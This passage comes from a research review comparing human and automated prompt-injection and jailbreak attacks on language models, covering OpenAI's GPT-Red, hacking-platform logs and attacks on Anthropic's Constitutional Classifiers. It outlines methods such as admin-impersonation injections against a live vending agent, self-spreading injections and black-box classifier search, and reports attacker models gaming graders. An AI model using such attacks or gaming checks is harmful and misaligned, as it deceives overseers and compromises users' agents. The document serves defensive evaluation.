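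| Search program, one run of up to 800 queries each | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The pooled crowd had fewer than 500 people on most scenarios, since not everyone tried all of them, but their many independent attempts were still compared with a single run of the program. Nasr and colleagues point out this imbalance. They found that the program's results varied a lot from run to run, and they think several runs per scenario would have helped it significantly.

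Comparing the program with individual participants avoids pooling their results, but only three of more than 500 participants tried all 29 scenarios. The program beat two of them, and the third did slightly better than the program. The program's 69% is 20 scenarios. The third participant's 75% doesn't match a whole number of scenarios exactly, but it is closest to 22 (75.9%), so the gap was probably two scenarios.

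It isn't clear how good these three were compared with the rest. A strong attacker might have attempted only the challenges most likely to win a prize, and the three may have put more work into some scenarios than into others. The program used the same rule to allocate its queries in every scenario. The researchers say the comparison would be more reliable if every person had made the same number of attempts on every scenario.

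Nasr and colleagues also describe people as more query-efficient than the program, writing that the best participant used as few as 50 queries, whereas the program needed 800 to reach 69%. However, the crowd's curve counts queries per person. If a hundred people each make 50 attempts and one of them succeeds, the curve records a success within 50 queries, even though the crowd sent up to 5,000. The curve supports the claim that some person often succeeded quickly, but not that the crowd as a whole used fewer queries than the program.

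The contest gave each side some advantages, unlike the time limit in Scale's experiment, which favored one side. The many participants could try different ideas at once, while the program had more information about some targets, such as the filters' confidence scores. At least some of the program's attacks on MELON used a full description of the defense, whereas the participants had to work out from the agent's behavior that there was a defense at all.

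### Success per attempt

The contest's success rates look very different when calculated as a share of all submissions. The researchers published these rates for five defenses, with six model settings for each. The highest rate for a defended model was 43.7%, and 23 of the 30 were below 10%. Low rates per submission are normal for an open contest. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million injection attempts against agents built on 22 leading models, and a little over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded.

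The table shows some of the rates from the smaller contest. Each row compares a defended and an undefended version of the same scenario and model.

| Defense | Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
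| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, the contest entrants' 0.2% is the share of submissions that succeeded on one scenario, while the search program's 69% is the share of scenarios it broke with up to 800 queries on each. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't show that people are hopeless at this. Most of the program's queries failed too, and in the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries up to the first success was 38.

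People succeeded more often against the defended version than against the undefended one in 17 of the 30 comparisons, less often in ten, and equally often in three. PromptGuard raised their success rate in five of six settings, and Protect AI raised it in all four where anyone's rate was above zero.

Nasr and colleagues don't explain this, and the figures aren't enough to conclude that the defenses helped the attackers. Different people may have attempted the two versions, and an attack found on one could be pasted into the other and succeed at once. People may also have worked on shortening attacks mostly for one version. Any of these could change a rate by more than a weak defense does. The figures are consistent with the search algorithm's results on the prompting defenses, which also showed little more protection than the undefended model, but they are too noisy to show this alone.

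MELON is the exception. It lowered the human attackers' success rate in five of six settings, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. The search program broke 89% of scenarios against it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this figure appears to come from the version that knew how MELON works, because the corresponding rate on Llama-3.3 70B, 95%, matches the one reported for the informed attacker. Secrecy seems to have protected MELON against contest participants, although a published method cannot stay secret for long.

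### The scenarios with no recorded success

Three of the defended rates are 0.0%, one for Gemini 2.5 Pro under MELON and two for GPT-5 under Protect AI, at low and medium reasoning. GPT-5 also has a rate of 0.0% at both settings without Protect AI, so its zeros don't show whether the filter works. Nasr and colleagues write that participants defeated every challenge in the study and that at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios, but they don't reconcile these statements with the zeros.

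There are several possible explanations. A single success among more than 2,000 submissions would round to 0.0%. The rates may also use the contest's stricter criterion, which required the user's task to be finished, while the 29-scenario comparison counted attacks that only achieved the harmful action. Or the three settings may not be among the 29, although that comparison did include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper doesn't give the number of submissions behind each rate, which would help to decide between these explanations.

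If exactly one of the zeros is a true zero and belongs to the 29 scenarios, the pooled rate would be 28 of 29, or 97%. That would hardly change the comparison with the program's 69%. It would matter more for the claim that people can always find a successful attack, because the apparent zeros involve some of the strongest models in the contest.

### What the researchers recommend

Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks are now good enough to expose weak defenses, but that no one should rely on them alone yet. A robust defense must resist these attacks, but resisting them isn't enough, because people succeeded on the shared scenarios where the search algorithm failed. The researchers add that developers shouldn't tune a defense just to defeat this particular algorithm, since that would repeat the mistake of tuning against a static list.

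The paper gives two reasons for caution about ranking people above programs. The average contest participant's results are a poor guide to what a skilled one can do, partly because some participants may submit the same text repeatedly, perhaps with a script. Comparing attackers by number of attempts is also unfair to programs, which may make orders of magnitude more attempts and still finish sooner. But the paper's general statements that people are the most effective attackers are more confident than its own comparison justifies, since a single run of the search algorithm outperformed two of the three people it could be compared with directly.

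Their advice on evaluation doesn't depend on the ranking. They consider an evaluation good if the evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defense and fail. They also warn against letting a grader model decide the result, because an attacker can fool it in the same way as the target.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep hiring human red-teamers and tell them exactly what defenses are in place, which is more than the participants in their own contest knew. They suggest that researchers who publish a defense first spend some time trying to break it by hand, since those researchers often know best where it is weak, and then release the code with a simple way for other people to type in attacks.

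## An attacker model trained by self-play against contest entrants

The search program that Nasr and colleagues compared with contest participants used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write its attacks. OpenAI instead trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and mostly learned to write prompt injections. Milad Nasr, the first author of the earlier study, also worked on GPT-Red.

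### Training the attacker and its targets together

OpenAI used self-play, in which a model improves by competing against opponents that are also learning. In each round, a defender model gets an ordinary task, such as searching a company's files. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually the result of a tool call. It then gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside server. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one. Software and other language models then check that the attack follows the rules. For example, it can't change something a real outsider couldn't reach.

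Only the submitted attack counts toward the rewards. GPT-Red earns a reward for a valid failure, meaning its attack followed the rules and the defender did the harmful thing. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If it were rewarded for resisting alone, it could learn to win by ignoring everything it reads.

Wallace and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller experiments. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it, but did worse against others and tended to repeat itself. Self-play against a single defender often had a similar effect, so GPT-Red faced many defenders with different strengths. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each model. Defenders became more robust when they trained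 against an attacker that kept learning than when they trained against a fixed one.

The attacker models also learned to exploit the scoring. In one task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. They mostly affect direct prompt injections, where the attacker only has to make the defender break some rule. Such a success may not matter for security.

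### The contest that supplied the scenarios

For the comparison with people, OpenAI used scenarios from the first round of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues had designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Eighteen involved agents with specialized tools, such as shopping or healthcare tools, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker controls the text of an existing review and must use it to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review is online.

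Most attacks therefore had to cause a harmful action and hide it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack needed more than 7 on every criterion.

The 464 entrants attacked 13 models from nine companies. The organizers hid the models' names and asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, so that the results would apply to the models alone. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Not counting four pilot scenarios, entrants broke all 37 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 13 on Claude Opus 4.5.

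GPT-5.1, which OpenAI later used for its comparison, was in only the second of the contest's two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model.

### What the 84% and the 13% count

In its post on GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the program succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. The company ran the test on an "internal mirror", its own copy of the contest. The paper by Wallace and colleagues describes the same result as an average attack success rate. Neither text gives the number of scenarios or the number of tries each side had.

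The 13% cannot be the contest's success rate per attempt, because the highest rate for any model was 8.5%. It also doesn't look like the share of scenarios that at least one entrant broke. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark of successful attacks, with at most nine per scenario for each model. Its 109 attacks on GPT-5.1 must therefore come from at least 13 scenarios. Even if all 37 scenarios were available for GPT-5.1, people broke at least 35% of them.

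The paper describes the contest data as attacks on function calling, in which a model uses software tools, so OpenAI's copy may have covered fewer scenarios than the contest. That probably doesn't explain the low figure. GPT-5.1 was more vulnerable in the tool-use scenarios than in the others, so people should have done better on that subset.

The 13% is probably the share of individual human attacks in the original dataset that worked. Wallace and colleagues write that this dataset consisted of scenarios with attacks written by people, and that they removed each attack and had a model write a new one. The paper doesn't say whether entrants wrote the original attacks for GPT-5.1 or for other models. If they wrote them for other models, many would fail for that reason alone.

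Another result in the paper fits this reading. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker and no access to the target, wrote one attack per scenario and did about as well as the contest entrants. Entrants made about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging. A single blind attempt would be unlikely to match the human figure if that figure reflected everything entrants achieved by revising and sharing their work.

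GPT-Red, by contrast, could test its attacks on the target before choosing one. In a related experiment, the paper counts a case as a success if at least one of the attacker's tries works. If the 84% figure uses the same rule, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's result after repeated tries with the result of single human attacks. The table compares the conditions as far as the sources describe them. Some details for GPT-Red come from its training, and the contest copy may have differed.

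| | Contest entrants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Open entry, very mixed experience | Reinforcement learning on the scale of a large post-training run |
| Seen before attacking | The whole conversation so far and the exact action to trigger | Usually the latest user message and the original tool output |
| Seen after a try | The agent's response, and the judges' verdict if they submitted | The agent's response, often with every step and the probabilities of its words, and feedback from judge models |
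| Tries | No limit reported | A limited number, not specified |
| Help with searching | Their own tools, if any | Could write code to test many variants at once |
| Choice of target | Any of 13 models under false names | GPT-5.1 in every scenario |

Entrants together broke at least 35% of the scenarios. Counting all of these would reduce the gap from 71 percentage points to at most 49, and possibly much less. But this would favor the entrants by pooling their successes, as most models in the contest drew 130 to 160 different attackers. The figures don't show how a skilled person would have done with the same number of tries as GPT-Red on each scenario. GPT-Red very probably did better than the typical entrant, but the comparison gives little evidence about whether it did better than the best ones.

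Wallace and colleagues may also have tested GPT-5.1 with a different reasoning setting from the contest's. The contest ran the model without extended reasoning, and OpenAI ran its later robustness tests with reasoning set high, but Wallace and colleagues don't say which setting they used here. If they turned reasoning on, attacks written against the model without it might have been less likely to work. Dziemian and colleagues ran only one model both ways, Kimi K2, and replayed attacks succeeded against it 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

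The comparisons between programs are cleaner because the programs attacked the same target in the same scenarios. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test attacks on the defender. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of test calls. So GPT-Red's success came partly from access to the target and partly from training.

### A vending machine and a coding agent

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

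GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Its attack used invented metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, but no person attempted the same task. Human attackers also use impersonation, and entrants in the Gray Swan contest posed as an authority or as the user in more than 111,000 attempts.

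The second case study used ten data-theft scenarios against Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It could choose which one to attack next and use what it had learned from earlier attempts. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and its starting model, GPT-5.5, three times each and measured how many scenarios each broke for the amount of text it generated. The two did about equally well on easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones, which is good evidence that the training helped. The test had no human attackers.

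*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that OpenAI disclosed a further result in September 2026. In simulations, GPT-Red found injections that made agents copy the planted text into their own emails and files, so that it could spread like a computer worm. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. The idea is older, since Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on worms that spread between AI agents.

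### How GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

The figure applies only to direct injections, in which the attacker is the user. Results on other tests were less impressive.

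| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeed |
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | None succeed, apart from one grading error |
| Attacks and scenarios kept out of training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is the hardest test in the table. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. On the worst of these held-out tests, the model failed almost half the time.

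The middle rows don't show whether people or programs are better at attacking GPT-5.6. The human attacks were static and came from a contest held months before the model existed, while GPT-Red wrote new ones and could test them. Nobody asked people to attack GPT-5.6 under the same conditions.

The result for GPT-Red is also no longer comparable with its 84% on GPT-5.1, because the paper reports an average over attempts, whereas the post describes the 84% as a share of scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a remaining rate of about 3.8% for "stronger" injections and notes that many would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

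OpenAI claims in its post that GPT-5.6's resistance did not make it less useful. The company tested the model's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and reports that its normal capabilities were unaffected.

However, the 0.05% measures resistance to the same attacker that helped train the model. Adversarial training in image recognition suggests that such protection may not extend to attacks the training didn't cover. A harder test would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure again. OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers in this way, but has not reported results from one.

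### Where GPT-Red is weaker

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks for forbidden content. Scale AI's red-teamers succeeded mostly with multi-turn jailbreaks, so GPT-Red's success with single injections doesn't contradict their result.

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), based on interviews with the researchers, reports that GPT-Red is not very good at using images or at attacks that involve a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers would find easy. OpenAI told the magazine that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses. One approach is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and ask it to find all the variations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) adds that human testers will continue to cover multi-turn and image attacks.

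The choice of target also matters. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1 seems not to have been one of them, since the paper lists models up to GPT-5.2 among those held out of training, but a close relative of the training targets is still easier to attack than an unfamiliar model. GPT-5.1 also predates OpenAI's use of strong automated attackers in training. Every target in the reported tests came from OpenAI, except possibly Vendy, whose underlying model the paper doesn't name, so it is unknown how well GPT-Red would do against another company's model.

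### Outside scrutiny

The developer of both the attacker and the target ran the comparison on its own copy of the contest, so outside checks would be valuable. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did not rerun the tests but told MIT Technology Review that self-play was a good approach and the results looked "very promising". She also expected human expertise to remain very important, and thought it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

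After the article appeared, another team contacted the magazine. They had found an attack very similar to the "Fake Chain-of-Thought" class, which OpenAI presented as GPT-Red's discovery, at around the same time. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack before the team first mentioned theirs publicly, and has added an acknowledgment to its paper.

No independent replication of the 84% result seems to have appeared by early October 2026. OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red private so that its abilities don't reach real attackers, so nobody else can rerun the comparison with the same program. Outsiders could still test other attackers on the contest's scenarios, because Dziemian and colleagues released the evaluation code, though not most of the attacks. OpenAI's comparison used only the contest's first round. Newer human results should also exist, since Gray Swan ran further rounds between early 2026 and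 August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

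## Logs from public hacking platforms

Public hacking platforms let anyone sign up, pick a puzzle and attack it by hand or with a script, whereas OpenAI chose the target, the attacker and the scoring for its comparison. The platforms' operators log every message, so they have data on far more attackers than a company could hire.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analyzed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free platform run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. From February 2024 to March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation, and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

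In most challenges, the user has to extract a secret string, or "flag", that a model has been instructed to protect. In others, the user has to make the model print an exact phrase or misuse a database or a command line. The platform checks solutions automatically, so these results don't depend on a fallible grader. Most of the targets ran on models that were already old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B.

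### Telling scripts from typing

Crucible has a chat page and an API, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code. The researchers still had to infer from the logs which users had automated their attacks. They grouped each user's messages on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. A session with over 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer in total counted as manual. For the rest, they trained a classifier on features such as the number of messages and the regularity of their timing. They then had Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious.

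The final count was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. The two models often disagreed: Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. A session counted as automated if either model flagged it. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably mislabeled some people who typed at a regular pace as automated.

### Which successes the rates count

The two headline rates are based on user–challenge pairs, each covering all of one user's attempts at one challenge. The table also shows other ways of counting the same logs. Some counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and the totals for each challenge.

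| Unit of counting | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 4,214 of 214,271 | 2.0% |
| One user on one challenge | 3,233 of 6,627 | 48.8% |
| The same, by hand only | 2,992 of 6,280 | 47.6% |
| The same, with any automation | 241 of 347 | 69.5% |
| One user, at least one challenge solved | About 990 of 1,674 | 58.9% |

Mulla and colleagues write in their abstract that 5.2% of users automated, but that figure is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627). Elsewhere they put the share of users at 3–5%, which would mean that only 50 to 84 people produced the 347 pairs.

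A user-challenge pair counted as automated if any of its sessions was automated, even if the user eventually solved the challenge by typing. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user had also tried typing attacks by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 that were purely automated. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless suggest that combining human creativity with automated search may work best. Their data don't support this, but they don't contradict it either, because people may have switched methods only after the first one failed.

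Counting by message probably reverses the ranking and puts manual work ahead of automation. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8.0 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated one. The automated figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because that would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, about 63,000 attempts remain for the automated sessions, or 72 each. On that rough estimate, users who worked only by hand needed at most about 50 messages per solved challenge, compared with at least 260 for users who automated.

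### Which challenges favored each side

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. The table shows four of these, with gaps of 11 to 67 percentage points, and two of the five exceptions.

| Challenge | Task | Users | Share who automated | Success by hand | Success with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | Extract protected information from a chatbot's instructions | 492 | 8% | 84% | 95% |
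| puppeteer3 | Make the model output a target phrase | 336 | 10% | 52% | 72% |
| turtle | Get a model with command-line access to run a forbidden command | 87 | 5% | 8% | 75% |
| popcorn | Reach protected content in a database | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| librarian | Reach protected content in a database | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| extractor | Extract knowledge that the model protects | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |

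Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is best at systematic exploration, while people sometimes do better when a challenge calls for creative reasoning. On the popcorn challenge, for example, an automated session failed 613 times before a slightly altered request made the model reveal the hidden entry in the same reply that refused to reveal it. On another challenge, a user typing by hand got the flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game.

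The data on individual challenges are too limited to confirm the pattern. Popcorn and librarian are similar database tasks, but automation did better on one and worse on the other. Only about four people used automation on librarian, and about four on turtle.

Manual attackers were faster when they succeeded, by a factor of 5.2 in the median case according to Mulla and colleagues. The exact size of the advantage is doubtful. The medians they give, 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 by hand, make it nearly eightfold. Neither ratio fits well with their median of 22 minutes for all successful users, more than nine in ten of whom worked by hand. They also report a median manual time for the popcorn challenge, although their results show no manual solutions to it.

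Mulla and colleagues point out that part of the speed advantage of manual solving comes from selection. Someone who can solve a puzzle in five minutes has no reason to write a script, so nearly all the quick solutions are manual. The recorded time also runs from the first message to the solution, including any breaks, so it can be longer than the time people spent working.

### Why the gap may not come from automation

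A rough check using the published rates suggests that the choice of challenges explains very little of the gap between automated and manual success rates. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by the number of people who automated on it gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate. If people had automated mostly on easier challenges, which would produce a gap even if scripts were useless, this average would be higher.

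Differences between the users could still explain the gap. Writing a script takes some programming skill and persistence, and both probably help users solve challenges even without a script. Suppose that skilled users solve 70% of challenges and everyone else solves 47%, whether or not they use scripts. If only the skilled users write scripts, the logs will show a gap about as large as Crucible's, even though the scripts made no difference.

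The manual group also includes everyone who sent a few messages and left, because short sessions counted as manual by definition. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer over the whole period. Mulla and colleagues discuss the selection of harder challenges for automation, but they don't compare users of similar skill or persistence. Comparing the same person's results with and without scripts would have been a better test, though people would still have chosen when to use them.

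Even if scripts did help, that would not show that programs are better than people, because a person still had to choose the approach, write the code and decide when to change it. The logs also don't show whether a program invented its messages or only sent a list that a person had written. Crucible's automated users were people with tools, whereas GPT-Red devised its own attacks after training.

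One user made 37,698 attempts on Crucible, more than a sixth of the total, whereas a commercial service can slow down or close an account that keeps sending suspicious messages. Commercial services also have layers of protection that most Crucible puzzles lacked, so attacks that worked on Crucible may not work on them.

Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents the company's own red-teaming agent, which turns an operator's plain-language instructions into attack scripts and sends the results to Dreadnode's platform for analysis and compliance reports. The Crucible figures may still be right, but it would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat the analysis.

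*AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark built on Crucible, avoids one of these problems by giving language models the same task description and starter code as human players. The models don't choose whether to automate, and they don't quit out of boredom. But the human results would still come from volunteers, so a comparison would depend on who signed up.

### How unequal the human players are

Success on Dreadnode's Crucible platform varied widely between users, 41.1% of whom never solved a challenge. Sessions from Singapore, the country with the most users, ended in a solution 13% of the time, compared with 25% for the United States. The platform hosted a Singapore government competition in 2024, which may have brought in many beginners.

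*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people tried to make three models, including ChatGPT, print a forbidden phrase or reveal a hidden key. Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody ever solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input.

The contest had a practice page, where 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded. Of the 41,596 prompts that competitors submitted for scoring, 83.2% succeeded, mostly because people submitted prompts that had already worked. Either figure could be reported as the human success rate. Most competitors wrote their prompts by hand, but some teams built software to test prompts in bulk and to help shorten them, so the results include some automation.

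In Tensor Trust, a game released in 2023, players write instructions to a model to protect a virtual bank account and try to break into other accounts. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) noticed that the leading players were reusing attacks on weakly defended accounts, which could raise their success rates. The researchers then ranked accounts and restricted attacks on lower-ranked ones.

Players could also read every attack on their own account, and successful ideas spread quickly. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed all 563,349 attack records from the game. They found that 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded. Attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time when the attacker had received the same text from someone else before first using it, compared with 4.1% when no one had used the text before. Received texts made up 8.9% of the attacks they analyzed for origin,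 but 23.2% of the successful ones that made the model grant access directly.

A player's success therefore depended partly on what other people had sent them. Chen and colleagues tested whether players reused the attacks they received, and did more than Mulla and colleagues to separate this reuse from the players' own habits. For each received attack, they picked up to five other texts that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. Of the attacks that had broken their own defense, players used 10.0% against someone else within a week, compared with only 0.03% of the comparison texts.

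Reuse was also concentrated among people who were already attacking. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, the chance of reuse was only 0.4 percentage points higher after receiving a successful attack than after receiving a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, it was 17.4 points higher. Chen and colleagues describe these results as associations because players might have learned about an attack elsewhere, but their design does compare texts for the same person at the same moment.

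Gandalf, a game from the AI security company Lakera, has had more than a million players since 2023. Each player tries to get a password out of a model, and the defenses get harder with each level. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a version for 15,448 users that assigned the model and the type of task at random, so better players couldn't skew comparisons between defenses by choosing particular ones. Players still chose how to attack, so the results can't be used to compare manual attacks with scripted ones.

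The average player solved between one and two of the six levels, depending on the model and the task. Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten three different defenses separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of these players beat the last level, which combined the three. The lowest figure came from the open-ended chatbot, although its levels were the easiest on average. Its easier early levels may have let more weak players reach the end.

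Pfister and colleagues also used the logs to estimate that ending a session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the defenses. This rule would especially hinder a script like the one on popcorn, which needed 614 tries. It would also lock out some innocent users, and how many depends on how often the defense blocks ordinary requests.

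## Long attacks on the safeguards of commercial systems

Unlike most targets on the hacking platforms, Constitutional Classifiers protect a commercial service, Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders have attacked them for thousands of hours, and both people and an automated attack have broken them.

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards that screen what a user sends and what Claude writes back. Anthropic wrote a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block, such as allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude generated many sample requests and answers from these rules, some of them translated or written in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work across many harmful requests. With one, an attacker can get help with a whole project without finding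 a new trick for each question.

### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first tests, which included a bounty program for a prototype. To win up to $15,000, participants had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each of ten forbidden questions in detail with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computation, so it might not have been practical to sell.

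Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted. He thought an attack that worked on some of the ten questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

Anthropic then built a version of the classifiers that used less compute and refused less often, and tested it automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. These included many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around classifiers. They succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The attacks were static, since Anthropic ran the same prompts with and without the classifiers.

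From February 3 to 10, 2025, a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons let anyone attack a system of this kind. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who didn't.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal because it fed the model parts of the answer and needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak. This supports Willison's objection, since an attacker who needs eight answers doesn't care whether one method produced them all.

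The people Anthropic counted spent a combined 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours per person. The winning team needed at most a week.

An automatic grader decided who passed a level by comparing each answer with one from an unprotected model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning it with better settings would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. The paper on the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes instructions for a different grader, which accepts an answer if it covers a set number of topics from a list.

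Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real service it could have updated them and investigated users who kept setting them off.

### The successor system

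*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a system that uses one fortieth of the computation of the researchers' baseline and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Small classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computation. Some of the classifiers are linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to the model's internal values.

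In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the successor to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is weak evidence that the successor is harder to break than the system in the demonstration. If the two were equally easy to break, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would still be e^(−1,700/3,700), or about 63%. The standard for success was also strict, since an attack that answered only seven questions would have counted as a failure.

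### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, only one attack had fully succeeded against the defense in over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. The institute believes its attack was the first automated one to succeed. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had worked without inside access, and that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

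The attack is black-box, and its only feedback is whether the system blocked a request, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search program also received the confidence scores of the filters it broke. The institute tested the attack on questions about biological misuse that it had not used during its search. The scores below come from a rubric that checks each answer for specific technical details, so they are not attack success rates.

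| | Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% (0% without the attack) | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| The same two scores with simple follow-up prompting | 68% and 80.4% | |
| Queries used in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | About $330 | About $210 |

The comparison with the 3,700 hours is imperfect because the people and the program attacked different versions of the defense. In the demonstration, people attacked a version that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The program described in the technical paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), attacked the biology classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they stood on November 27, 2025. The paper also mentions a small number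 of other successful attacks on the defense that people had found or helped to find, so the demonstration's single universal jailbreak wasn't the only human success.

The automated program worked only on the classifiers, and the researchers used a simple jailbreak found by a person to get past the model's own refusals. The $330 covers the search but not the months spent developing the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help.

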